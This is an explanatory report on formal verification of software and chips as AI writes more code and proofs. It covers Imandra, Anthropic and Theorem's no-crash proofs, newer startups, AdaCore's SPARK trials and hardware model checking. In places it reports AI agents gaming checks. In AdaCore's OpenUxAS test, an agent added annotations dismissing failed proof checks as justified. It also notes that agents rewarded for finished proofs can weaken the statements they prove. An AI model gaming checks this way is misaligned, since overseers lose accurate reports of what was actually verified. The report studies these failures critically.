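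Another question about the transport program is better evidence that a prover helps. The program starts emergency routing when at least three of four conditions hold. The question was whether two of them, valuable cargo and a tight deadline, are always enough to trigger it on an approved air route. They are, because the third condition, a journey of less than 72 hours, is always met by air, as the program's longest flight takes 24 hours. ImandraX proved this, while Grok Code Fast 1 got it wrong and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the wrong answer before correcting itself.

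A fairer baseline would use current language models and let them run the code and write their own tests, as coding agents now routinely do. Imandra has published the data and scripts, so others could try this.

### When the translation is wrong

If the language model mistranslates a program, ImandraX will correctly analyse a program that differs from the original. In the benchmark, a rival model that analysed the original correctly would then lose marks for a correct answer. Lin and colleagues don't report how often CodeLogician mistranslates. They describe its output as functionally equivalent to the source at the chosen level of detail, but in *AI reasoning where correctness matters most*, Imandra claims only to be "striving" for equivalence. Harmonic uses a fixed compiler for the translation step.

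Suppose a programmer implementing the fee rule mistakenly gives the lower rates to orders of 1,000 shares or more, instead of more than 1,000. A language model translating the program into a formal model might correct this to the intended "more than 1,000". ImandraX would then prove that the fees in the formal model are right, though the program would still charge the wrong fees on orders of exactly 1,000 shares.

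CodeLogician can catch some mistranslations by generating a test from each region and running it on the original code. But the three sample orders in the table above would miss this one, because the two versions differ only at exactly 1,000 shares. The paper's own example, a discount for orders above 100, has the same weakness, since the two tests it prints use orders of 0 and 101. Adding tests on both sides of every boundary would be an easy improvement.

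One of the paper's case studies may contain a mistranslation. CodeLogician reported that the payments program accepted a negative amount, and its counterexample was a payment of −10,834 in which the payer and receiver had the same blank name. But the full program in the appendix rejects both negative amounts and payments from a firm to itself. Either the appendix shows a partly corrected version, or the translation left out these checks and CodeLogician reported a bug that the original program didn't have.

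### Customers and deployments

Imandra sells online access to its tools as "Reasoning as a Service", with plans at $25, $129 and $799 a month. It has separate products for banks and exchanges, which they can use to model and audit a trading venue and to test the connections other firms use to send orders to it.

Goldman Sachs is the best-described commercial user. *Financial Compliance with Automated Reasoning*, a case study on OCaml's website, reports that Imandra modelled and verified the auction order book of the bank's SIGMA X MTF venue in 2017, and that the verified models are now used to check trades there in real time. It doesn't give the price or the number of faults found. The software company Itiviti also announced that it would use Imandra's technology to connect new clients to its trading network, in a partnership covered by Finance Magnates.

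The government payments to Imandra on public record are small. Inknowvation's *Advances in automated reasoning for rigorous analysis of ML/AI algorithms with Imandra* lists a US Navy award of $147,312 for work that ended in April 2020. Inknowvation's *Imandra* and *The Imandra Automated Reasoning Engine* list two US Air Force awards, of $46,933 and $45,387. All three were first-phase awards, which normally pay for feasibility studies, not deployments. Imandra's *Automated reasoning for government, intelligence, and defense* also describes work with DARPA, the US military's research agency, on the resilience of financial markets, but gives no contract value.

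Other claims are harder to assess. Imandra's home page, *Industrial formal verification for the age of AI*, names Citi and the exchange operators Euronext and TMX without explaining what any of them uses. In a February 2024 announcement, reproduced in Markets Media's *AI Startup Imandra Gains Traction Across European Exchanges* (2024), Imandra said it supervised the technology behind about 25% of European share trading. It didn't name an exchange or explain what "supervises" meant.

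The newest agreement is with BLOX Markets, which plans to open a US share-trading venue called Openpool. Imandra (2026) announced in June that BLOX will publish the venue's message format as a formal model. Imandra's software generates simulators from this model, which trading firms can use to test their systems before connecting to the venue. BLOX's engineers will also use CodeLogician to check the venue's code. Openpool still needed regulatory approval at the time of the announcement.

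## Can new companies prove AI-written software correct at scale?

The usual example of how much work a software proof takes is seL4, the core of an operating system, which an Australian research group verified in 2009. Its 8,700 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The group's engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the code, according to their own retrospective, cited in Langley's *We have proof automation now* (2026). Startups such as Theorem, &Truth and Sequent are betting that AI has removed this barrier.

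The companies are probably right about the proofs themselves, but somebody still has to decide what to prove. Langley explains that once a statement is correct, it hardly matters what its proof looks like, as long as one exists. Langley mentions two exceptions. A messy proof can be harder to repair when the code changes, and a very complicated one can exhaust the checker's memory.

Suppose a project takes one month to specify, one month to program and 20 months to prove. If AI makes the proving a hundred times faster, the total falls from 22 months to 2.2, and the specification takes almost half of that time. Another hundredfold speedup in proving would save only about six more days.

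Speed-ups are hard to measure because few people do the same proof twice. A June presentation by Lean (2026) describes how Ilya Sergey, a co-founder of &Truth, verified a safety check in the compiler for Move, a language for blockchain programs. With Claude's help, Sergey wrote 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, four or five times faster than the estimated five to six months without AI. Claude did the repairs and routine cases, but Sergey had to supply the new proof strategies. Today's models are better. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction a blockchain accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and the company would not be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of the work.

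### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic and Theorem avoided most of the work of specification in the project they announced on October 22, 2026. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that they took 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by fuzzing. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. To use OSS-Fuzz, developers write a small test program that passes any string of bytes to their library, for example to a function that reads XML files.

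Such a test program already implies the specification that no input should make it crash. The researchers automatically converted the tests into formal statements of this kind, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude then had to prove that no input under 64 MB would cause a crash.

The proofs are about compiled machine code for RISC-V, a family of chips with a fairly simple instruction set. In such a model, the machine's state is the contents of its memory and registers, and each instruction is a rule for getting from one state to the next. The model also needs rules for Linux, such as what happens when a program makes a system call to read a file. A proof about machine code doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, because any mistake the compiler made is already in the code that the theorem describes.

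For example, a function might read text up to the closing quotation mark. Its machine code loads the byte at some address, compares it with a quotation mark, adds one to the address and repeats. To prove that every load is safe, Claude has to find a fact that holds on every pass, such as that the address never goes beyond the end of the input. If the code doesn't check for the end, an input with no closing quotation mark makes this fact false, and Claude can't complete the proof. Claude can then patch the code to stop at the end of the input and prove the patched version safe.

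Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. That proof is three times as long as the one for seL4 but establishes much less. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, as well as that it doesn't crash.

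The attempts also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. Anthropic says some had gone undetected for years. One, in the widely used XML library libexpat, could make a program overrun the memory set aside for its data. Finding these bugs is useful even to someone who distrusts the proofs, because a developer can confirm a bug by running the program. But where Claude patched a library first, the theorem applies only to the patched version, so anyone still running the old one has no guarantee.

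People wrote most of this software long before coding agents existed, so the project is only indirect evidence about AI-written code. In a smaller but more relevant experiment, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of Python, and the researchers applied Verus, a verification tool for Rust, to it. An agent that writes the program can choose a design that is easy to prove correct, which it can't do with a library that already has millions of users.

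### What the theorems guarantee

The project covers 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each, the theorem is that the program, running on the modelled RISC-V chip and Linux system, exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer put in the code). According to Kim's *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (2026), the programs are single-threaded, so they do one thing at a time, and statically linked, so each program's file contains all its library code.

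This leaves out a good deal:

| Not covered | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct results | A decompression library returns the wrong text without crashing |
| Functions the test never calls | The test reads XML files but never writes one |
| Other programs that use the library | An application passes the library memory that it has already released |
| Several threads | Two threads change the same data at once |
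| Inputs of 64 MB or more | Somebody opens a very large file |
| Other compiled versions | A laptop runs the library on an Intel chip |

Claude proved that one program, the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib, conforms to the published standard for the format, but most software has no such standard.

The last row of the table affects the most people. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips and link them dynamically against glibc, the usual standard library on Linux. The verified programs use musl, a simpler library. Eight days after the announcement, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about a complete x86 program that uses glibc, which they believe is the first of its kind. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) illustrates the extra work with a function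 that compares two pieces of text. The function takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version with musl, but 316, with 45 jumps, in the glibc version used on Zellic's processor.

Zellic and V12 had started only in mid-September, which suggests that the difficulty of x86 can be overcome with enough effort. Their result is still narrow. It assumes one specific model of processor and no outside interference with the program, which links glibc statically. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, before the program's own code runs.

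### What the newer companies offer

Of the four newer companies below, only Sequent has a paying customer whose proof its backers and the press have described in any detail.

| Company | What it aims to verify | Method | Already done | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| &Truth | Code in many languages | Proofs built on Lean | Public launch in October 2026 | Verification tools and open-source libraries |
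| Sequent | Blockchain contracts first | AI finds proofs, HOL4 checks them | Proof for the exchange Curve | Software for other industries |
| Pramaana Labs | Answers about tax and medicine | Rules and claims in Lean | A system that checks answers | Coverage of the US tax code and clinical protocols |
| Logical Intelligence | Software | Energy-based models and Lean | Lemmas about cryptographic code | Wider use of its models |

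&Truth has the broadest plans. It emerged from secrecy with $70 million in funding and intends to build on CSLib, a Lean library for computer science. According to Kim, the company says that AI speeds up verification at least 100 times and that its own automation adds another factor of 100, but its announcement included no benchmark results. A combined factor of 10,000 would have cut seL4's 20 person-years to about half a working day. A co-founder's Move proof, done with general-purpose AI a few months earlier, was four or five times faster. Even if the company is right about speed, the second factor of 100 would be little help to a customer who still needs a month to write the specification.

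Sequent, in London, has chosen a much narrower market. Tech.eu's *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (2026) reports that it will start with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. They suit verification because they are usually short and a single mistake can be very expensive. Sequent's chief executive, Charles Cooper, leads Vyper, a language for such contracts, and in 2021 accidentally introduced a flaw into its compiler. Two years later, attackers used the flaw to take more than $60 million from Curve and other projects, according to Dina's *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (2026). Sequent's other founder, Ramana Kumar, found the bug in Lean's kernel described in the first section.

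An engineer using Sequent's tool, Alan, states a rule in plain language, such as that no user can withdraw more than their balance. AI looks for a proof, and HOL4, a proof assistant that contains no AI, accepts or rejects it. For one type of Curve's pools, which hold depositors' money, Alan has proved that no user can take more than a set limit from the depositors, whatever they do and in whatever order. This theorem is far more useful to Curve than one about crashes. Someone must still check that the formal rule matches the English one and that the limit is low enough. A proof about a contract's source code also wouldn't have prevented the 2023 theft, because the fault was in the compiler. Kumar is well placed to deal with that problem, having co-created CakeML, a compiler proved correct down to machine instructions.

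Pramaana Labs verifies answers, so it competes with Amazon's service more than with Theorem. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Pramaana rewrites the rules of a field, such as the tax code, in a formal language and turns each question into a formal claim. A proof engine then either returns a proof that Lean can check or identifies the rule that the answer breaks. The company says it has never produced a confidently wrong verified answer, but this claim is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers experts have checked and how they chose them. Pramaana cites AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for competition mathematics, as evidence that AI can automate the proofs. AlphaProof's results are little evidence that Pramaana translates the rules and the user's question correctly. As in Amazon's service, errors are most likely in that translation.

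Logical Intelligence differs mainly in how it looks for proofs. Pebblebed's *Logical Intelligence*, a profile by an investor in the company, describes its interest in energy-based models. These models score how well a whole candidate answer fits, whereas language models write an answer one word fragment at a time. The company's prover, Aleph, has automatically proved some lemmas about cryptographic code written in Rust. If energy-based models are better at finding proofs, customers will get more proofs for their money, but each proof will guarantee no more than before. Even with better search, every prover will sometimes fail to give an answer, because Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given behaviour.

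### How to specify a sorting function

"Doesn't crash" is a specification that suits almost any program. Most other requirements are specific to one program, and they are easy to get wrong even when everyone knows what the program should do. Suppose a customer asks an AI for a function that sorts numbers, and the AI proves that the output is always in order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. The obvious corrections leave loopholes too:

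| Requirement | A wrong function that satisfies it | Its output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Always return an empty list | (nothing) |
| It is in order and as long as the input | Replace every number with 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| It is in order and contains the same values | Drop repeated numbers | 1, 3 |
| It is in order and contains each value as many times as the input | None | 1, 3, 3 is the only possible output |

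In Lean, the last requirement looks like this:

```
theorem sort_correct (l : List Int) :
    (sort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort l).Perm l
```

The first half means that no number is larger than any that comes after it, and the second means that the output is a rearrangement of the input. Together they determine the output, but they don't limit how long the function takes. A function that tried arrangements until it found one in order would satisfy the theorem, even though it might have to go through about 2.4 quintillion of them to sort 20 numbers.

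### Who writes the specification, and who approves it?

Any current model could write the sorting theorem, because sorting is in every textbook. Writing a theorem is harder when the requirement depends on choices nobody has written down. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, somebody has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations must not be interrupted. An AI can guess the answers, but the proof will succeed just as well if the AI guesses wrong.

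Tolmach and Klaus also cite a test of AI-written specifications for Verus, in which some specifications left out assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong outputs and some rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. Rewarding an agent for finishing proofs may even encourage bad specifications, because the agent can get the reward by weakening the statement it has to prove.

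AI is more dependable when it looks for faults in a specification. One agent could write the specification, and another could try to write a useless program that satisfies it. The second agent would succeed within seconds for the first three requirements in the sorting table, and a customer who can't read Lean would see at once that "0, 0, 0" is the wrong answer.

Another approach is to have a second agent approve the first agent's work. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude rewrite CPython, the program that runs most Python code, in Lean, one function at a time. Each Lean version had to match the original on tens of thousands of inputs before the agents tried to prove anything about it, and it counted only if an agent that hadn't written it approved it. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of the total. The work also led to 418 bug reports, about 55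 of which describe ways that ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

Review by a second agent is reasonable here because the agents are describing what CPython already does, so their descriptions can be tested. But tests can't reveal what a bank wants from a payment system that doesn't exist yet, and two copies of a model may misread a requirement in the same way. The cryptography company Axiom, which is unrelated to the mathematics startup, sensibly has Lean check the proofs and people review both the specification and the formal model of the code.

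Google DeepMind verified the code behind the messaging app Signal in November. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes an agent that wrote the specifications under human guidance and a team of other agents that wrote the proofs on their own. Lean accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification, so the proving agents couldn't pass by proving a weaker statement. The verified properties are much more demanding than the absence of crashes. One is that somebody who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages.

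Whoever approves a specification should know what the software is for and be accountable if it fails. That person could not read the 6.5 million lines of proof that DeepMind's agents wrote for Signal. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for ARM machine code, or roughly 500 pages. That is still a lot to review for one product, but the rules for ARM code can be reused for the next one.

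## How are established verification vendors adapting to AI-written code?

Some companies sold verification long before AI could write a proof, mostly to industries where failures are very expensive or regulators demand evidence of safety. AdaCore has sold programming tools to makers of aircraft, trains, cars and defence systems for more than 30 years. Its prover, GNATprove, is open source. Customers pay for support and, according to Arm's *AdaCore Solution Briefs*, for evidence that their software complies with industry standards. MathWorks and TrustInSoft license programs that analyse code for errors. Galois mainly sells its experts' time, often to the US government. For blockchains, Certora offers a prover for smart contracts, and Runtime Verification combines its own tools with expert reviews.

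Coding agents give all these vendors more code to check. To sell its products, AdaCore argues in *AI Will Multiply Your Code Output. It Will Also Multiply Your Liability* (2026) that customers will need more protection as they ship more software. But agents can now also write proofs, work that customers used to pay some of these companies to do.

### Checking a midpoint with a contract

Search programs often compute the midpoint of a range, usually as `(low + high) / 2`. This formula is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but it can overflow in the same way as the Java inventory program in the first section. If `low` and `high` are both 1.5 billion, their sum is 3 billion, which is above the 32-bit limit of 2,147,483,647. Java would give −647,483,648 as the midpoint.

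SPARK, AdaCore's language for provable software, is a subset of the older language Ada. A SPARK programmer can give each function a contract, which consists of a precondition that must hold before the function runs and a postcondition that must hold afterwards:

```
function midpoint (low, high : Integer) return Integer is
  ((low + high) / 2)
with
  Pre  => 0 <= low and low <= high,
  Post => low <= midpoint'Result and midpoint'Result <= high;
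```

GNATprove turns this into a list of claims, called proof obligations, and passes them to SMT solvers. One obligation is that the sum fits in an integer whenever the precondition holds, which is false when both inputs are 1.5 billion. The programmer can fix this by changing the formula to `low + (high - low) / 2`. The difference is between zero and `high`, and adding half of it to `low` can't give more than `high`. The new formula still needs the precondition, because without it `low` could be −2 billion and `high` could be 2 billion, making the difference too large for an integer.

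GNATprove has to show that the precondition holds at each call to `midpoint`. It can then use the postcondition without examining the function again. This helps when an AI wrote the function, because a reviewer can concentrate on the contract. In a February 2026 AdaCore demonstration, a contract for binary search exposed faults in a couple of corner cases of an AI-written version.

AdaCore grades SPARK proofs by how much they cover. "Silver" means the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows or reads beyond the end of an array. "Gold" adds proofs of chosen properties, like the postcondition above, and "Platinum" means a full proof of what the code should do. The contract for `midpoint` does not reach Platinum, because a function that always returned `low` would satisfy it.

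### Overestimating every value

Abstract interpretation, the method behind MathWorks' Polyspace Code Prover and TrustInSoft's analyser, can find the same overflow without a contract. For each variable, the tool computes a range that includes every value the variable can take, and perhaps some that it can't. If `low` and `high` can each be anything from 0 to 2,147,483,647, their sum is between 0 and 4,294,967,294. Part of that range exceeds the limit, so the tool issues a warning. If earlier code keeps both inputs to at most a billion, the sum can't exceed 2 billion and the tool rules out an overflow. For a loop, the tool enlarges the ranges until another pass through the loop would add no new values.

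A tool that overestimates in this way won't miss an overflow unless the tool has a bug, but it may warn of one that can never happen. For example, a tool that tracks only ranges gives a false alarm on the corrected formula because it doesn't record that `low` never exceeds `high`. It calculates that half the difference could be as much as 1,073,741,823, and adding that to the largest possible `low` gives 3,221,225,470, which is too big. More elaborate tools also track how variables are related, which avoids some false alarms but takes more time and memory.

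| Code, assuming 0 ≤ `low` ≤ `high` | Contract-based proof | Analysis of ranges alone |
|---|---|---|
| `(low + high) / 2` | Fails, with a counterexample | Correct warning |
| `(low + high) / 2`, with both inputs at most 1 billion | Succeeds | No warning |
| `low + (high - low) / 2` | Succeeds | False warning |

Abstract interpretation suits existing code because nobody has to annotate the code first. However, it usually checks for a fixed list of errors, while a contract can also specify what a function should do.

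### Proof tools that agents can call

SPARK engineers used to spend much of their time writing contracts and the intermediate facts that guide the solvers. *Verifying LLM-Generated Code* (2025) removed annotations from a set of SPARK programs and tested whether a language model could write them. GPT-4o produced correct annotations in 50.7% of cases.

AdaCore now expects customers to bring their own AI model, and it adapts its tools so that the model can use them. It publishes free "skills", written instructions that an agent reads before a task, including one for using GNATprove. According to its July newsletter (AdaCore, 2026), customers can also connect an agent to CodeSonar, AdaCore's bug-finding tool for several languages, and have the agent work through the warnings until none remain. A similar connection for GNATprove, published as AdaCore's *mcp*, is still a proof of concept. On November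 26 AdaCore went further with GNAT Foundry, which combines AI code generation with SPARK proofs. In *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, AdaCore promises that GNAT Foundry "proves every line", though how useful that is depends on what it proves about each line.

AdaCore is also looking beyond SPARK. *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust* (Barker, 2026) reports that the company is working with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University on Verus, a verification tool for Rust. MathWorks has added an AI assistant, Polyspace Copilot, which the company's product list describes as optimized for its analysis tools.

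### Galois tries Claude as a proof writer

In September 2025 Mike Dodds of Galois had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, use Lean to formalize a 2009 paper he had co-written on concurrent programs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* explains that Claude read the paper and wrote a plan. Dodds wrote almost no Lean himself. He acted as project manager, telling Claude to start each stage, state the theorems with placeholders for the proofs, and then fill in the proofs.

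Claude completed about half the plan in 2,535 lines, about 1,232 of them proofs. Dodds thought the work had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. Claude could correct most of its mistakes with a little help, but a few conceptual errors did a lot of damage because Lean accepted the code. Claude had written its misunderstandings into the comments and then relied on them. An expert had to find the errors and undo their effects.

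The trial covered one paper, and Dodds estimated the time by hand without measuring it. The speed result is also out of date, since Claude produced the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem within a year. But wrong definitions that Lean accepts are still a concern.

In October 2025 Dodds reported a second trial, in which Claude wrote more than 50 proofs from prompts alone in an older prover called ACL2. Claude translated them from *Software Foundations*, a textbook series, so it had worked proofs to follow. It also built a server that lets agents use ACL2 directly.

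Claude became noticeably better at proofs after it got a tool for inspecting unfinished proofs, so Dodds suggested that tools for agents should be stricter than tools for people and return more detail about failures. Dodds, whose employer sells specialist verification work, also predicted that general-purpose AI would make much of the field's careful specialist work obsolete.

### AdaCore's tests of translation and proof

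AdaCore hopes that AI will move old C and C++ code into SPARK. Its *Migrating C to Ada SPARK with Agentic AI* (2026) describes a partial translation of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. An agent translates one file, runs curl's existing tests, and revises the code until GNATprove can prove it to Silver level. A file of 200–500 lines takes 10–30 minutes and costs a few cents. The article lists nine completed units with nothing left unproved, although its diagram marks one of them as "proof pending".

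The article calls a translation that passes the tests "behaviorally equivalent" to the original, but neither the tests nor Silver, which covers only run-time errors, can establish that. AdaCore also tells customers in its newsletter that a Silver program can never crash, but such a program could still crash if it contains unproved C code, as curl does, or runs out of memory.

AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) reports a harder test on OpenUxAS, a US Air Force research platform for groups of drones, written in C++. An agent wrote tests covering 98% of the part that manages sensors, then quickly produced about 1,000 lines of SPARK that behaved like the original in those tests. When asked to prove the code to SPARK's Silver level, the agent proved almost nothing and added annotations that dismissed the failed checks as justified. In an Ada forum post, *How to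 easily use AI Skills with your Ada projects*, Mairk also warns that models may "cheat" unless they have good tests and a narrow task. A reviewer therefore has to look for dismissed checks as well as failed ones.

One cause of the failure was the same as in the midpoint example. The agent had copied the C++ number types, which allow any 32-bit value, so GNATprove couldn't rule out overflows. The proofs became possible once the agent worked out narrower ranges from the requirements, the message formats and the original code. Another cause was a mistake in the C++ code that the agent had copied. The code could calculate that a sensor covered an area of ground that was almost infinite or had a negative width. The tests used the C++ version as the standard, so they couldn't expose a fault that both versions shared.

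An engineer worked part-time with the agent for a couple of weeks to get much of the code to Silver. Later, using a first draft of the skill, the agent completed the proof automatically. But the engineer had based the skill on lessons from this same project, so the result doesn't show how much the skill would help with unfamiliar code.

AdaCore's *MARS Rover GNC* (2026) is better evidence, because it used the skill on a different program, which estimates the position of a simulated rover. The agent reached Silver in about four hours. AdaCore describes this as autonomous, but the engineer had first asked for tighter number ranges and then rejected one of the agent's proposals. The proof also assumes that each calculation starts from values within certain limits. The program makes 13 predictions between GPS corrections, and the engineer wanted a Gold proof that the values stay within those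 limits throughout. The agent could write suitable contracts but couldn't prove them because of floating-point rounding. Some of the properties it tried to prove were false.

An AI agent had a clearer success with proof maintenance. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a seven-year-old proof that no longer worked with the current prover, although the code was still correct. Ochem, AdaCore's chief product officer, expected the repair to take several days by hand, but the agent did it in about an hour. The case was favourable because the specification and most of the reasoning were already in the code. Such repairs are also common, because every proof that a customer keeps for decades will need them.

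AdaCore's October posts reported more ambitious results, including Platinum proofs of AES, SHA-256 and HMAC, three standard cryptographic algorithms. AI wrote the code and the proofs with no human guidance, starting from specifications in Cryptol, a language Galois created. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), agents wrote a much larger collection of security software in SPARK, including the protocol that protects web traffic. GNATprove settled 49,280 proof obligations, and Philipp estimates that supervision cost 20–40 times less. But only selected cryptographic functions are proved to produce correct results, while the rest are proved to run without errors. Philipp also found that the prover alone wasn't a sufficient check.

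### What regulators require of a tool

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, gives the older vendors an advantage even over competitors with better proofs. A supplement lets developers use formal proofs in place of some tests. But before they rely on a tool for a check that the standard requires, they must qualify it, which means showing that it does the check reliably. A team that uses GNATprove instead of testing for overflows needs documents that define which errors GNATprove should detect, and tests showing that it detects them. This evidence applies to a particular version used in a particular way, which is one reason customers value AdaCore's "sustained branches", older versions of its tools that it continues to support.

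Qualifying a language model this way would be very hard, because its answers vary and its maker may replace it within months. But a developer doesn't need to qualify the model if people or qualified tools check everything it writes. A regulator that trusts those checks can accept the code without trusting the model. AdaCore already sells such tools, and its customers need them more as they generate more code.

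This protection applies only where a regulator requires it. No equivalent rule requires a blockchain project to use Certora's prover or hire Runtime Verification. The advantage may not last in aviation either. A competitor willing to pay for the work could qualify a tool built on Lean, and AI could help with the paperwork.

### What cheap proofs threaten

AdaCore's trials suggest that some of the expertise vendors often cite as another advantage is easy to copy. Its engineers know how to arrange code so that a prover can handle it, and they have put much of that knowledge into a free skill file. Knowledge of the application, such as the fact that a sensor can't cover a negative width, is harder to replace, but the customer who builds the sensor probably has more of it than AdaCore does.

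Companies that charge for specialists' time are the most exposed, because large customers can now do more of the work themselves. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company is verifying its own cryptographic library with Lean and AI agents. In GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype developed with Microsoft Research, a team approves a plan, an agent writes the code, and Verus checks the proof. If GitHub made this a standard feature, many programmers would have little reason to look for a specialist vendor.

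Tolmach and Klaus, of Runtime Verification, discuss how Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalize some of Anthropic's software. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but argue that finding them doesn't establish that the software is correct. They say their company is using AI to take on verification projects that would have been infeasible a few years ago, and they expect the difficult work to be choosing specifications and assumptions. This plan is reasonable for a consultancy, but it depends on customers being willing to pay for a good specification when they can get a long list of bugs almost for free.

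Part of the appeal of AdaCore's SPARK language was that ordinary engineers could learn it more easily than a proof assistant such as Lean, because solvers did most of the proving. If AI agents write the proofs, ease of use for people matters less, and customers may prefer to stay with Rust or C. AdaCore's work on Verus, a verifier for Rust, gives it something to sell to those who stay with Rust.

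## How does the chip industry use formal verification, and what does AI add?

Chipmakers buy proofs mainly because a fault in finished silicon is so expensive, whereas aircraft makers buy them partly because regulators accept them as evidence. That expense made chips the largest commercial market for formal verification. A software company can release a patch in an afternoon, but a chipmaker has to correct the design, wait months for the factory to make a new version, and sometimes replace chips it has already sold.

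In 1994, Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor at Lynchburg College, found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374, when the answer is about 1.33382. The division circuit looked up values in a table, and some of the entries were missing. Byte magazine estimated that the fault affected one in 9 billion random divisions, so a tester who tried a billion would have had about a 90% chance of missing it. Few users would have noticed, but Intel offered to replace the processors and took a charge of $475 million. It later began to use formal proof routinely in its work on arithmetic circuits.

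Three years later, people discovered that a short sequence of bytes could freeze a Pentium until someone restarted it. Operating system updates worked around that fault, but a chipmaker can't count on every hardware fault having a software remedy.

### Checking that two circuits do the same thing

Engineers usually write a chip design in a language such as Verilog or its successor, SystemVerilog. The code describes how the chip's registers, which are small internal memories, change on each tick of a clock. Software then converts the code into logic gates and rearranges them to make the chip smaller and faster.

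Equivalence checking proves that the gates still implement the code. The tool pairs up the registers in the two versions and uses a solver to check whether any combination of inputs and stored values would make a pair differ. Nobody has to write a specification, because the code serves as one. But if the code is wrong, the gates can be wrong in the same way and still pass.

Some tools therefore compare the code with a C or C++ program that the engineers already trust. *FormalRTL* (2026) names two such tools, HECTOR from Synopsys and Jasper C Apps from Cadence. A comparison with a trusted division program could in principle have exposed the gaps in the Pentium's table. Comparing the gates with the code would have exposed them only if the table in the code was complete.

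### An arbiter that grants two requests at once

Model checking needs a written property, but it can find faults in the code itself. Take an arbiter, a circuit that decides which part of a chip may use something shared, such as the path to memory. If it lets two parts write at the same time, they can corrupt each other's data. An engineer might reason that a requester should get access if it asks and the other requester doesn't already have it:

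```
always @(posedge clk) begin
  gnt0 <= req0 && !gnt1;
  gnt1 <= req1 && !gnt0;
end
```

Here `req0` means that requester 0 is asking and `gnt0` that it has access. Both grants start at 0, and `<=` sets the value for the next clock cycle. The requirement that the two never have access together takes one line:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) !(gnt0 && gnt1));
```

Chip engineers call such a line an assertion. A model checker finds that this one is false, and gives a counterexample:

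| Clock cycle | `req0` | `req1` | `gnt0` | `gnt1` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In cycle 1 nobody has access, so both requests succeed. A simulation would find the fault only if both requests arrived together while the arbiter was idle. The engineer can fix it by making requester 1 wait when requester 0 is also asking:

```
gnt1 <= req1 && !gnt0 && (gnt1 || !req0);
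```

Now requester 1 can have access in the next cycle only if it already has access or requester 0 isn't asking. In either case `gnt0` will be 0, so the assertion always holds. However, requester 0 can keep access forever, so an engineer who added a second assertion, that every request succeeds within eight cycles, would get another counterexample.

This arbiter has two registers, each holding 0 or 1, so it has four possible states. Each extra one-bit register doubles that number, and a circuit with 300 of them has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. *Formal Verification Fundamentals Remain Non-Negotiable In The New Verification Revolution*, a Semiconductor Engineering article promoting Siemens' tools, describes how model checkers handle so many states. They ignore any logic that can't affect the property, and replace details such as the exact data on a wire with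 symbols.

If that isn't enough, engineers use bounded model checking, which covers only a set number of cycles from the starting state. A 50-cycle proof covers every possible sequence of inputs in those cycles, far more than simulation could, but it doesn't show what happens in cycle 51. The Tensordyne bugs that Harmonic's Aristotle found took 110,000 cycles to appear.

### A wrong assumption that hides the fault

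Engineers also have to tell the tool which inputs a circuit can receive, or it will return counterexamples that could never happen. Suppose the engineer believes that the two requesters take turns, and adds this line:

```
assume property (@(posedge clk) !(req0 && req1));
```

The tool now proves that the original, faulty arbiter is safe. The proof is valid because if requests never coincide, neither do grants. But if requests can coincide on the real chip, the fault is still there. The assumption may have been true at first and become false when another team reused the arbiter with different requesters.

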